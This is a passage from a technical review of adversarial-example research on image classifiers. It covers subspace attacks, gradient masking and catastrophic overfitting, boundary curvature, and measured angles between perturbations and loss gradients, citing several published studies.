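Let f(x) be a score that is positive for the class under attack, and let η(x) be the gradient of f at x, scaled to length 1. A subspace V is *adversarially viable* with parameters α and δ if the projection of η(x) onto V has length at least α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs in that class. If V is random, this fraction is also averaged over draws of V.

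A random subspace with k of d dimensions is viable with

α = √(k/d) − t and δ = 2e^(−t²d/2)

for any t between 0 and √(k/d). For 49 dimensions on MNIST and t = 0.1, α is 0.15 and δ is about 0.04. In higher dimensions the guarantee is much tighter. For one hundredth of ImageNet's dimensions and t = 0.01, α is 0.09 and δ is about 0.001.

A random subspace would need about a quarter of all dimensions to keep half of the gradient's length. An attacker who knows the gradients can keep more with fewer dimensions by choosing the directions along which the gradients of many inputs have the largest components. If these directions hold 80% of the squared length of η on average, the paper's bound implies that their span is viable with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.27. Universal perturbations are the case in which V has one dimension.

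Viability alone doesn't determine how many inputs an attack can fool. That also depends on the margin,

m(x) = f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖

which is the distance to the boundary if f is linear. For a linear model, the share of inputs that an attack in V can fool is at least the share with m(x) ≤ αε, minus δ. This also identifies the common curve in the results of Godfrey and colleagues, who did not try to find a formula for it. In a two-class linear model with a Euclidean budget, the curve is simply the share of inputs whose margin is below a given value.

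The paper gives an example with standard Gaussian data and a linear boundary through the origin. In 784 dimensions, a typical input has length 28. An attacker confined to a random 28-dimensional subspace, with a budget of 5.3, can move about 68% of one class across the boundary.

Curvature makes small subspaces more costly. Suppose the gradient has length G at x and changes by at most L per unit of distance. Along the projected gradient, the score starts to fall at a rate of αG, but the rate may shrink by L for every unit of length. After a step of s, the score is guaranteed to be no higher than

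f(x) − αGs + Ls²/2

The guaranteed fall is greatest at s = αG/L, where it equals α²G²/(2L). The proof therefore guarantees success only for margins up to that value, however large the budget. With G = 1 and L = 0.1, the limit is 5 in the full space. In a subspace that captures a quarter of the gradient's length (α = 0.25), the limit is 0.31, a sixteenth as large, because it is proportional to α².

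If the other class occupies a ball and x lies outside it, a subspace through x may miss the ball completely. In that case, no perturbation of any size confined to the subspace can reach the other class.

A second theorem assumes that the gradient stays nearly constant within some radius. If the gradient's length is at least β and the gradient changes by at most θ within that radius, the theorem replaces α with α − θ/β. As with a single direction, the guarantee disappears once the gradient can change by a fraction α of its length.

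To test the bounds, the researchers ran PGD in random subspaces against several networks, including a LeNet trained to separate MNIST zeros from eights. The attacks always fooled at least the predicted share of images. However, the predictions used θ = 0 with an unlimited radius, which assumes that the gradient never changes. The paper doesn't prove this for a trained LeNet, because its theory of trained networks covers only two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The experiment therefore shows that the linear prediction was a safe lower estimate for this network, but doesn't confirm a guarantee.

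### Moving at a right angle to the gradient

If V is orthogonal to the gradient at x, then α is zero and the bounds give no guarantee. The 2022 preprint of *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* goes further and claims that no movement within such a V can bring x closer to the boundary. This is true for a linear score but not in general for curved ones. In the circle example, a step of 3 at a right angle to the gradient reaches the boundary.

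The preprint's own theorem on balls shows the error. Suppose the inputs of one class are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. A step of 0.2 in any fixed direction then moves at least 98% of them out of the ball. Yet the gradient at each input lies along the line to the centre, and in so many dimensions a fixed direction is nearly perpendicular to that line for most inputs.

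The 2023 version restricts the claim to convex scores, which excludes the inside of a ball. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so a step orthogonal to the gradient can't lower the score or change the class, but it can reduce the distance to the boundary. For example, if the score is the larger of x₁ and x₂ and the boundary is where the score equals 0, the gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 0). Moving from there to (2, 0) reduces the distance to the boundary from 2.24 to 2, although the score stays at 2 and going further in that direction never changes the class. Viability is a useful sufficient condition when the gradient is nearly constant, but an attack can succeed in a subspace that isn't viable.

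### Weights that training never changes

Some subspaces are orthogonal to the data rather than to the gradient. If every training image is black at a certain pixel, that pixel contributes nothing to the network's output during training, so ordinary gradient descent leaves the weights attached to it at their random starting values. An attacker who brightens the pixel makes those weights affect the output.

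Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this to data in any linear subspace P. Their network has d inputs and m hidden rectified linear units. As in the MALT paper's theorem, training changes only the first layer and leaves the part of each weight vector orthogonal to P at its starting value, because each update is a weighted sum of inputs in P.

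Let P have d − ℓ dimensions, leaving ℓ dimensions off the data, and suppose k of the m units are active at an input. The gradient of the network's output is a sum of the active units' weights. Under standard initialisation, its component orthogonal to P has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For MNIST, 153 of the 784 principal components hold 95% of the variance. If the digits lay exactly in that 153-dimensional subspace and half of the units were active, the bound would be 0.45. In the linear approximation, an output of 3 would then fall to zero within an off-data step of about 6.7. An input with entries of size 1 has length 28.

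A large gradient doesn't guarantee an error, because some units switch on or off as the input is perturbed. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that a successful perturbation exists. Its direction is the same for every input, apart from a sign that depends on the predicted class. It doesn't follow the gradient, because it uses all the units, while the gradient includes only the active ones. They used all the units because they could not otherwise bound the effect of units that switch on. When half of the units are active, the perturbation has a cosine of about 0.7 with the part of the loss gradient orthogonal to the data subspace, and a lower cosine with the whole gradient.

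This second theorem requires far more off-data dimensions than hidden units. Specifically, ℓ must be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows at most three hidden units for MNIST-sized inputs. The researchers call this a limitation of their proof technique. The result about the gradient does not have this restriction.

Tanay and Griffin produced a tilted boundary by letting a classifier overfit. This mechanism is a second cause of tilt, which comes from the random starting weights and remains after training. Smaller starting weights reduce the tilt in proportion. A penalty on the squared weights also reduces it, by multiplying the off-data weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step. At 0.999 per step, these weights shrink to 37% of their starting size after 1,000 steps and to less than 1% after 5,000.

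Melamed and colleagues reduced the first layer's starting weights in a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. PGD then needed longer perturbations off the data subspace and in the full space, but attacks within the data subspace worked about as well as before.

### Directions with no effect

Some off-data directions are harmless. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes perturbations that leave a network's output exactly unchanged at any size. For a linear layer with n inputs and m outputs, these perturbations form a subspace of dimension n minus the rank of the weight matrix, which is at least n − m because the rank is at most m. If a network's first layer reduces 784 pixels to 100 numbers, at least 684 independent directions have no effect on the later layers.

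Any perturbation splits into a harmless part and a part orthogonal to it, and only the second part affects the layer's output. The harmless part can be large enough for a person to see. Rectified linear units can make more perturbations harmless, because a unit that is already off stays off when its input falls further. Which additional perturbations are harmless depends on the image.

The off-data gradient can be large even when most off-data dimensions are harmless. In the network of Melamed and colleagues, the m hidden units can respond to at most m independent off-data directions, so at least ℓ − m of the ℓ off-data dimensions are harmless. With three hidden units and 631 off-data dimensions, that is at least 628, which leaves at most three in which the gradient can be large.

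Harmless directions also give little protection against an attacker confined to a random subspace. A linear classifier for the ten digits has at least 774 harmless dimensions out of 784, but a random 49-dimensional subspace almost never lies entirely within them. Projecting a weight difference onto such a subspace keeps about a quarter of its length.

### Rank within an image and rank across images

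*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) argues that adversarial perturbations have an inherently low-rank structure. The theoretical argument uses the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the class scores. With C classes, the rows span at most C dimensions. In the linear approximation, the shortest perturbation that makes a rival class's score equal to the correct class's score is a multiple of the difference between those two classes' rows, so it lies in the span of the rows.

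For ImageNet, the span of the Jacobian's rows has at most 1,000 of about 150,000 dimensions. The argument covers one image and one linear approximation. Liu and colleagues extend it to PGD because the loss gradient at each step is also a combination of the Jacobian's rows. But the Jacobian changes with the image, so successive steps can lie in different subspaces, and their sum may lie in none of them. Under the max norm, PGD also replaces the gradient with its signs, which generally takes the step out of the span.

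The empirical evidence comes from running PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 random images per setting. The ImageNet networks were a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. Another ResNet-50 was tested on CUB-200, a dataset of bird species. About 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200. The changes were more concentrated around zero for the adversarially trained network.

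The researchers appear to have treated each colour channel of each image as a grid of numbers, computed these singular values for each grid, and averaged the changes. These averages are weak evidence even for the rank of a single perturbation. For example, mirroring a photograph leaves all its singular values unchanged, although the difference between the two versions can have a high rank.

The rank of a single perturbation, viewed as a grid of pixels, is also different from the dimension of a set of perturbations. A perturbation of one pixel has rank one as a grid, but the perturbations of all the different pixels together span the whole input space. A fixed pattern of random noise has full rank as a grid, but adding it to every image uses only one dimension. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their 2016 singular values from a matrix with one boundary normal per image, so those values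 do indicate how many dimensions the perturbations share across images.

Even when the perturbations for different images span only a few dimensions, a single image can still have many adversarial directions. In a two-class linear model, for example, the shortest perturbations for all inputs lie on a single line, but a budget of four times an input's distance to the boundary gives that input 16 orthogonal adversarial directions.

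The reverse can also happen. If a class fills a ball, the shortest perturbations for different inputs point outwards in every direction, so together they span the whole space. But an input near the surface has no two orthogonal directions that both succeed if the perturbation budget is only slightly larger than its distance to the boundary.

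## Measured angles between perturbations and the gradient

Neither the rank of a perturbation nor the number of adversarial directions determines the angle between a successful perturbation and the loss gradient. Researchers rarely measure that angle directly, and more often compare two attacks on the same image or the gradients at two nearby points.

### Negative inner products

The most direct report is a single sentence in the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from many random starting points within the max-norm limit until the cross-entropy loss levelled off. Some of the adversarial perturbations had a negative inner product with the loss gradient at the original image, and the correlation with the gradient weakened as the limit grew. PGD was maximising the loss for the correct class, so a negative inner product means the same here as in the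 earlier examples.

The random starting points alone can't explain this. For an MNIST-sized gradient with normally distributed entries, a random start typically raises or lowers the linearised loss by only about 3% as much as a full FGSM step. Later steps that aligned even slightly with the original gradient would have outweighed a start that lowered the loss. In the runs that ended with a negative inner product, the later steps must have been nearly orthogonal to that gradient or pointed against it.

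The runs also ended far apart, at similar losses but with angles close to 90 degrees between them. If these angles are measured at the original image, they limit how well the perturbations can align with the gradient on average. If many perturbations are scaled to length 1 and the average cosine between pairs is ρ, their average has length about √ρ. Their average cosine with any fixed vector, including the gradient, is therefore at most about √ρ. For a typical angle of 85 degrees between pairs, that limit is 0.30, which is low enough that a few negative values are unsurprising.

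The sentence doesn't give the share of perturbations with a negative inner product, how negative the values were, or which networks produced them. A literature search found no other study that counts successful perturbations whose inner product with the loss gradient at the clean input is negative, so the published evidence that they are common is indirect. The strongest evidence is the LeNet result on perturbations that work with either sign, which implies a minimum share but doesn't measure the actual share.

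*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports how often cosines are negative, but its cosines are between the gradients of different terms in an attacker's objective. The attacker wants a ResNet-110 to misclassify CIFAR-10 images while keeping the scores of an adversarial-example detector low. At 1,000 clean images, the gradient for causing an error and the gradient for suppressing one of the detector's scores had a median cosine of −0.03, and 54.2% were negative. At 1,000 successful PGD examples with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the median was −0.76 and 99.8% were negative.

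At those adversarial examples, a step that raises the classification loss therefore also tends to raise the detector's score. With a cosine of −0.76, the direction that is equally good for raising the loss and lowering the detector's score is about 70 degrees from the best direction for either. An attacker who gives more weight to the detector may have to move against the classification gradient for part of the way. The study did not compare the finished perturbations with the loss gradient at the clean image, so it doesn't provide the missing count.

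### The cosine between FGSM and PGD

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared the perturbations that FGSM and ten-step PGD find for the same image. In a two-class linear model, the cosine between the two perturbations would be 1. If both attacks move every pixel by the full limit, the cosine is 1 − 2f, where f is the share of pixels that they move in opposite directions.

Some of the results for CIFAR-10 with a max-norm limit of 8/255 were:

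| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average FGSM–PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training, 20 epochs | 3.0% | 0% | 0.29 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training, 100 epochs | 43.0% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Trained on PGD examples | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Trained on FGSM examples, successful run | 33.5% | 26.0% | 0.70 |
| Trained on FGSM examples, failed run | 73.0% | 0% | 0.07 |
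| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 71.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 |

A cosine of 0.72 means that about 14% of pixels move in opposite directions, and a cosine of 0.06 means that about 47% do, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A low cosine means that the gradient at the image points in a different direction from the most damaging perturbations that PGD can find. In the failed FGSM run, the network seemed robust to single-step attacks, but AutoAttack fooled it on every image. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for such networks. The loss rose sharply near the image and then dropped quickly, so a full-length FGSM step overshoots the peak.

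However, the cosine does not separate masked networks from ordinary ones. The ResNet-18 with 100 epochs of ordinary training had a cosine as low as that of the failed FGSM run. FGSM left 43% of its images correctly classified, while PGD fooled it on all of them, so its gradient was also a poor guide to the errors PGD found. Gomes reserves the term "gradient masking" for defences, but masked and ordinary networks seem to differ only in degree. After only 20 epochs of ordinary training, the cosine was higher and a single step fooled the network on almost every image, so the linear view describes the briefly trained network much better.

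The evidence has some weaknesses. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that each network was tested on only about 200 images, and the preprint still contains drafting notes. Gomes also found that the values depend on the network design, so each design needs its own robust network as a reference.

The average cosine with the FGSM step also doesn't determine how many perturbations have a negative inner product with the gradient, because the step keeps only the gradient's signs. For a gradient g = (4, 2, 2, 1), the perturbations (1, −1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1) both have a cosine of 0 with the step, but their inner products with g are 1 and −1.

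PGD also follows gradients. If it starts at the image, its first step is uphill on the loss, so it may never find a successful perturbation that begins by lowering the loss. In the second of the earlier three-class models, PGD moved towards rival k and missed the error on the other side. A low FGSM–PGD cosine is good evidence that the local gradient is misleading, but a high cosine does not rule out successful perturbations that point against the gradient.

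### How single-step training hides errors

The failed FGSM run in the table is an example of a problem that Tramèr and colleagues analysed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. When training replaces each image with its FGSM version, the network can lower the loss either by removing the errors near the image or by changing its gradient at the image so that FGSM no longer finds them. Only the first solution makes the network robust, because the second leaves the errors in place.

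They studied the adversarially trained Inception v3 from their GAAS tests. Its training attack, Step-LL, moves the image along the signs of the gradient towards the class that the network considers least likely. This gradient differs from that of the loss for the correct class, but a poor linear approximation weakens both attacks in the same way. With a max-norm limit of 16/256, the error rates were:

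| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random half-step, then a gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient half-steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One gradient step computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

A perturbation built on another network caused the trained network to make more errors than one built on the trained network itself. The trained network is therefore less robust than it looks in the second row, where it makes only a few more errors than on clean images. The worst attack in a wider set of transferred attacks raised its error rate to 40.8%.

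The third and fourth rows differ only in the first half-step. Following the gradient in that half-step was better than moving at random for the ordinary network, but worse for the trained network. The result on the trained network is strong evidence of masking, because a random half-step carries no information about where the errors are.

The cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations averaged 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the trained one. (Two random directions in an input of this size typically have a cosine of about ±0.002.) The trained network's gradient was longer on average than the ordinary network's, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, so its loss was not flat near the images. The researchers plotted the loss around an image along the signs of the trained network's gradient and along an orthogonal direction, which they chose from another Inception network whose adversarial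 examples transferred. The loss was sharply curved close to the image, and the trained network's gradient predicted the loss farther out poorly.

Training also made the network's own perturbations weaker against other models. Single-step examples built on the trained network fooled the ordinary Inception v3 36.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% for examples built on an ordinary Inception-ResNet. If the trained network had only learned to resist strong perturbations, its examples should not have become easier for other networks to classify.

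Adding a random step during training did not solve the problem on MNIST. A network trained that way correctly classified over 90% of the randomised single-step examples, but only 18% of PGD examples. Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its training perturbations from other, fixed networks, so the network being trained can't influence them. This reduced Inception v3's highest error rate on transferred examples from 40.8% to about 34%. It also made the single-step attack a better approximation again, although multi-step attacks computed directly on the network still worked.

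### A collapse within one epoch

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked gradient alignment in a network as masking developed. Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random point within the max-norm limit around it. It compares two gradients and doesn't involve an attack. Its value is 1 if the loss is linear within the limit.

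They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM examples with a limit of 8/255. For about 22 epochs, training seemed to work. PGD found losses that were on average at most 5% higher than those from FGSM, so a single step was nearly as good as many. Then, around epoch 23, the network changed abruptly:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
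| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The FGSM–PGD cosine dropped at the same time. The gradients at nearby points were now almost perpendicular, so the gradient at the image was of little use even a short random step away. This collapse is known as catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found low gradient alignment even in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

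To see why, consider a network with only this filter, which it applies to 100 separate patches of the image. A patch contributes to the gradient only if the filter's output there is positive. If all patches have equal weight, the cosine between the gradients at two points is

(patches active at both points) / √(active at the first × active at the second)

If 4 patches are active at the image and a little noise activates 49, including 2 of the original 4, the cosine is 2/√(4 × 49), or 0.14. None of the numbers in the formula can be negative, so in this model the gradient can turn by at most a right angle. The alignment of 0.05 observed in the ResNet-18 also fits a gradient that became uninformative on average, rather than one that consistently pointed the wrong way.

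The network learns masking during training. Before training, the ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that a single-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters and patches has an alignment of at least 0.5, however large the limit on perturbation size.

Wong, Rice and Kolter had recommended a random start before the FGSM step to avoid the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the random start works mainly by shortening the perturbation, which keeps it where the linear approximation is more accurate. With perturbations limited to 8/255, networks trained with the random start kept 45.6% accuracy under PGD. Plain FGSM reached 45.4% with a step of 7/255 but 36.4% with the full 8/255 step, even though the researchers stopped training before the collapse.

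They then added one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. With this penalty, called GradAlign, FGSM training no longer collapsed on CIFAR-10, even with perturbation limits up to 32/255, though each run took about three times as long. This is good evidence that the change in gradient direction causes the collapse.

### How far curvature turns the shortest perturbation

The cosines so far depend on fixed limits and on particular attacks. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) uses the loss itself to bound the length of the shortest perturbation. For two classes, it uses the quadratic model, in which a perturbation r changes the loss by g·r + ½ rᵀHr.

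Let c be the rise in loss that changes the answer, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, which must not be negative, and u the eigenvector of length 1 that belongs to ν. The Euclidean length of the shortest successful perturbation r* is then at least

(‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

and at most

(|g·u|/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

The lower bound assumes the best case for the attacker, in which the steepest and the most curved directions coincide. A step of length s can then raise the loss by at most ‖g‖s + ½νs², so the perturbation must be long enough for this amount to reach c. The upper bound comes from stepping along u, with the sign that makes the slope positive. A long enough step in this direction causes an error, so the shortest perturbation can't be longer than that step.

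The bounds don't give the direction of r*, but the quadratic model does. At the shortest perturbation, r* must be parallel to the loss gradient at its end point, g + Hr*. Curvature therefore turns r* away from g and towards directions in which the slope increases. For example, take a gradient of length 1, a required rise of 1, and a single curved direction at 60 degrees to the gradient:

| Curvature ν | Lower bound | Length of r* | Upper bound | Angle between r* and g |
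|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0° |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 24° |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 42° |

As ν grows, the angle approaches 60 degrees. More curvature also makes the shortest perturbation shorter, because the slope increases along the way.

On CIFAR-10, the absolute cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 for an ordinary ResNet-18, or about 65 degrees. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, the average rose to 0.90, or about 26 degrees. The sign of the cosine is arbitrary because u and −u are equally valid eigenvectors. Fine-tuning also greatly reduced the large eigenvalues of the Hessian. Both changes keep the shortest perturbation closer to the gradient in the quadratic model.

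Like Jetley and colleagues, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the Hessian from the change in the gradient over a finite step, so the measured curvature depends on the step length.

Another of Gomes's measurements gives a rough check on the angle between the shortest perturbation and the gradient at the image. Gomes used DeepFool to find a nearby boundary point for each image, then took the difference between the new class's score and the original class's score and compared its gradients at the image and at the boundary point. If DeepFool finds the nearest boundary point, the gradient there is parallel to the shortest perturbation. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.78 (about 39 degrees) for the ResNet-18 with 20 epochs of ordinary training, 0.34 (about 70 degrees) for the one with 100 epochs, and 0.85 (about 32 degrees) for the network trained on PGD examples.

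Even in the ordinary network with an FGSM–PGD cosine of 0.06, the shortest perturbations pointed partly along the gradient on average. The two results are compatible because PGD uses the whole max-norm limit, while DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so the gradient has less distance over which to change direction. However, DeepFool also follows gradients, and the gradient of one score difference leaves out the other rival classes, so its inner product with the cross-entropy gradient can be negative.

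### Less curvature after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' fine-tuned network was much harder to fool than the original, but simple attacks on it worked nearly as well as complex ones. On CIFAR-10, with a max-norm limit of 4/255, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM, which follows the gradient once, and 56.9% under 20-step PGD. The original network's accuracy fell from 38.0% under FGSM to 0.2% under PGD, so a single step was clearly inadequate against it.

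To test whether lower curvature causes the robustness, they trained networks to have low curvature without using adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, penalises the change in the gradient after a short step in the direction of the gradient's signs. With perturbations limited to 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified no CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD. The CURE version classified 36.3% correctly, compared with 43.7% after standard adversarial training. An attack without gradients gave similar results to PGD on a larger CURE network, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robustness.

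This is compatible with the view of Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on too much linearity, because linearity can be sufficient for adversarial examples while curvature makes them worse. In the quadratic model, a network with no curvature still has a perturbation of length c/‖g‖, which is short if the gradient is steep. Perturbations best match the linear view in adversarially trained networks, where FGSM–PGD cosines are around 0.7.

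### Angles at the decision boundary

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measured the angle at which a straight path crosses the decision boundary. Some paths ran between pairs of test images, and others ran from test images to adversarial examples. On each path, they located the crossing point by bisection. They then sampled 5,000 points extremely close to it, used an attack to project each sample onto the boundary, and calculated the direction in which the projected points varied least, which is approximately perpendicular to the boundary.

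Both kinds of path tended to cross the decision boundary at a slant. The paths to adversarial examples were closer to perpendicular, as expected of attacks that search for short routes. The researchers show the angles in histograms and describe the difference only in words, so its size is hard to judge.

They also found that the loss gradients were not perpendicular to the boundary, and attributed this to the presence of more than two classes. The three-class formula from earlier shows how large the effect can be. At a boundary point where the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the third class still contributes to the cross-entropy gradient, although it is not one of the tied classes. If the scores are linear and the three weight vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, the gradient is 19 degrees from the perpendicular. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, it is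 29 degrees from the perpendicular.

A perturbation could therefore cross the boundary at a right angle and still differ in direction from the loss gradient at the crossing point. The gradient at the original image may differ more, because the class probabilities change along the path and the scores may curve. Tanay and Griffin had argued that slanted boundaries make linear classifiers vulnerable, and Bell and colleagues suggest much the same for networks. To test this, they trained networks on digits projected onto a low-dimensional subspace and penalised the part of the gradient outside it. Accuracy under attack rose slightly, but they considered the gain against PGD too small to call the networks robust.

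## Boundary distances in fifty-dimensional subspaces

The angle of a single crossing does not show how close the decision boundary is in other directions. Paiton and colleagues measured these distances in subspaces of up to 50 dimensions around CIFAR-10 images. Unlike GAAS, their search does not require a positive inner product with the loss gradient at the clean image.

### The shortest perturbation, then the next at a right angle

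The search first looks for the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image. It then repeatedly looks for the shortest such perturbation orthogonal to all the previous ones. Perturbed images must keep their pixel values between 0 and 1. Each search covers fewer directions than the one before, so the perturbations get longer or stay the same length.

In a two-class linear model, this search would find only one direction, because nothing orthogonal to the weights changes the lead. With ten classes and linear scores, each of the nine rivals can add a direction, so the search can find at most nine. (This ignores the pixel limits, which can bend a perturbation slightly out of the span of the weights.)

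A curved boundary can allow many more perturbations. If the earlier circle of radius 5 were a ball in 3,072 dimensions, the search would find one perturbation of length 1 and 3,071 of length 3, and the longer ones would reach the boundary with either sign.

Paiton and colleagues tested two copies each of a ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training using perturbations of length up to 0.5. They used 100 test images, ten from each class, that both copies classified correctly. The search stopped after finding 50 orthogonal adversarial directions, which it did for every image, so 50 is a lower limit on the number of such directions. GAAS had found an average of 44 on its more vulnerable MNIST network, with much longer perturbations. They then drew 100 random directions from each image's subspace and measured the distance to the boundary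 along each one.

### How quickly the distance grows

The study reports the accuracy of the ResNet-50s at several perturbation lengths for the first ten directions. Dividing by the accuracy on clean images gives the number of images, out of 100, that each direction had fooled by that length:

| Training | Length | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
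| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

The distances for the ordinary network are very short. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each entry by 0.0018, which would be lost in rounding to 8 bits per entry. For the adversarially trained network, a perturbation of length 1.12 made the network classify a ship as a car, and a person might make the same mistake at first glance. Another image still clearly showed a horse after a perturbation of length 1.2.

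Over all 50 directions, the perturbation lengths grew less than proportionally with the number of directions, which is hard to explain with linear scores. For at least 43 of the 100 images, the ordinary network's first perturbation was longer than 0.1 and its tenth was shorter than 0.25, so the tenth was less than two and a half times as long as the first. In a ten-class linear model, an exact search would find at most nine directions. An inexact search can find more, because each imperfect perturbation leaves some of the gradient for later ones, but when little of the gradient remains, the step must be much longer. Paiton and colleagues do not make this comparison.

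On MNIST the lengths grew much faster. A perturbation of length 2 along the first direction fooled the ordinary network on about 98% of images, but one of the same length along the fifth fooled it on only about 15%. The result for CIFAR-10 may therefore not hold for every dataset.

The distance along *random* directions in the subspaces also grew smoothly and sub-linearly as the researchers added dimensions. This is weak evidence about the boundary's shape, because a flat boundary would also produce sub-linear growth. If a k-dimensional subspace contains the normal to a flat boundary, the typical distance along the directions that reach the boundary grows with √k, though half of all directions would never reach it.

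A check on the sampling is more informative, though it covers only one image. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the researchers drew ten batches of 100 directions from the image's 50-dimensional subspace and averaged the boundary distances in each batch. The ten averages had a mean of 0.0933 and a standard deviation of 0.0007. An average of 100 independent values varies a tenth as much as a single value, so the individual distances had a standard deviation of roughly 0.007, less than a tenth of the mean. If the boundary were flat, the middle half of the distances would span a factor of 3.6. The boundary around this image must therefore be about equally far away along most of the directions included in the averages.

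The training method affected these distances more than the network design did. The two ordinary networks hardly differed, while the adversarially trained WideResNet had more distant boundaries than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, as expected from its higher accuracy under attack. Paiton and colleagues trained only one network of each kind on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they trained five from different random starts, and the distances varied less between networks for a given image than between images for a given network.

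### Principal curvature and the shape operator

Distances alone don't determine how the boundary bends. When you take a small step along a curved boundary, the boundary's normal turns, and the shape operator is the matrix that gives this turn for every step. In certain directions, called the principal directions, the normal tips only forwards or backwards along the step, not sideways. The amount it turns per unit length in each of these directions is a principal curvature.

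A cylinder of radius 5, for example, has a curvature of 0.2 around its circumference and 0 along its length. A sphere of radius R has a curvature of 1/R in every direction. The κ in the theorem on universal perturbations is half of this curvature. A boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures, or 3,071 for CIFAR-10, and the mean curvature is their average. As before, a positive value means that the boundary bends towards the image.

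Rectified linear units have no useful second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues trained networks with a smooth alternative, the exponential linear unit. They measured curvature in ten adversarial directions for each of 50 images. They also restricted the shape operator to a subspace to compare curvature in adversarial directions with curvature in random directions and in the whole input space.

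Near test images, the boundaries of ordinary networks tended to have negative mean curvature, so on average they bowed away from the image. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, especially close to training images, which fits the drop in loss curvature that others had measured. The WideResNet had a similar profile, though that test covered only ten images and eight-dimensional subspaces.

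Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) had already found the bias towards negative curvature in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. They examined LeNet and Network-in-Network near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, and more of the rest were negative than positive.

This can be consistent with *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), which attributes universal perturbations to shared directions of positive curvature, because the mean covers thousands of directions. If ten principal curvatures were 1 and the other 3,061 were −0.01, the mean would be about −0.007, even though the boundary bent strongly towards the image in ten directions.

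The curved directions matter for attacks. Fawzi and colleagues took 200 directions, shared by many images, in which the boundary curved strongly towards or away from the image. Projecting an adversarial perturbation onto the span of these directions preserved on average 64% of its length for LeNet and 60% for Network-in-Network, compared with 25% for random noise.

They also used the sign of the mean curvature to detect adversarial examples. A perturbed image just across the boundary is on the other side of the same surface, so the sign should be reversed there. On CIFAR-10, the sign was as expected for 93% to 97% of original and perturbed images. The signs in the table of these results are the reverse of those in the text. Detection became less accurate when the perturbations were two or five times as long, because curvature is a local property.

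Curvature at the nearest boundary point can't explain how many short orthogonal perturbations an image has. Suppose the region for the correct class is a square with the image at its centre. The boundary is flat at each of the nearest points, yet two orthogonal directions reach it at the same distance, with either sign. The number depends on how the boundary turns between the crossing points, at corners or along bends.

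### A test of the curvature formulas on spheres

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier researchers used incorrect curvature formulas. The usual method starts from F, the difference between the two tied scores, and computes the eigenvalues of

PHP / ‖∇F‖

where H is the Hessian of F and P removes the part of a vector that lies along the normal. They tested two published versions on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1/R up to a sign, and compared them with their own formula:

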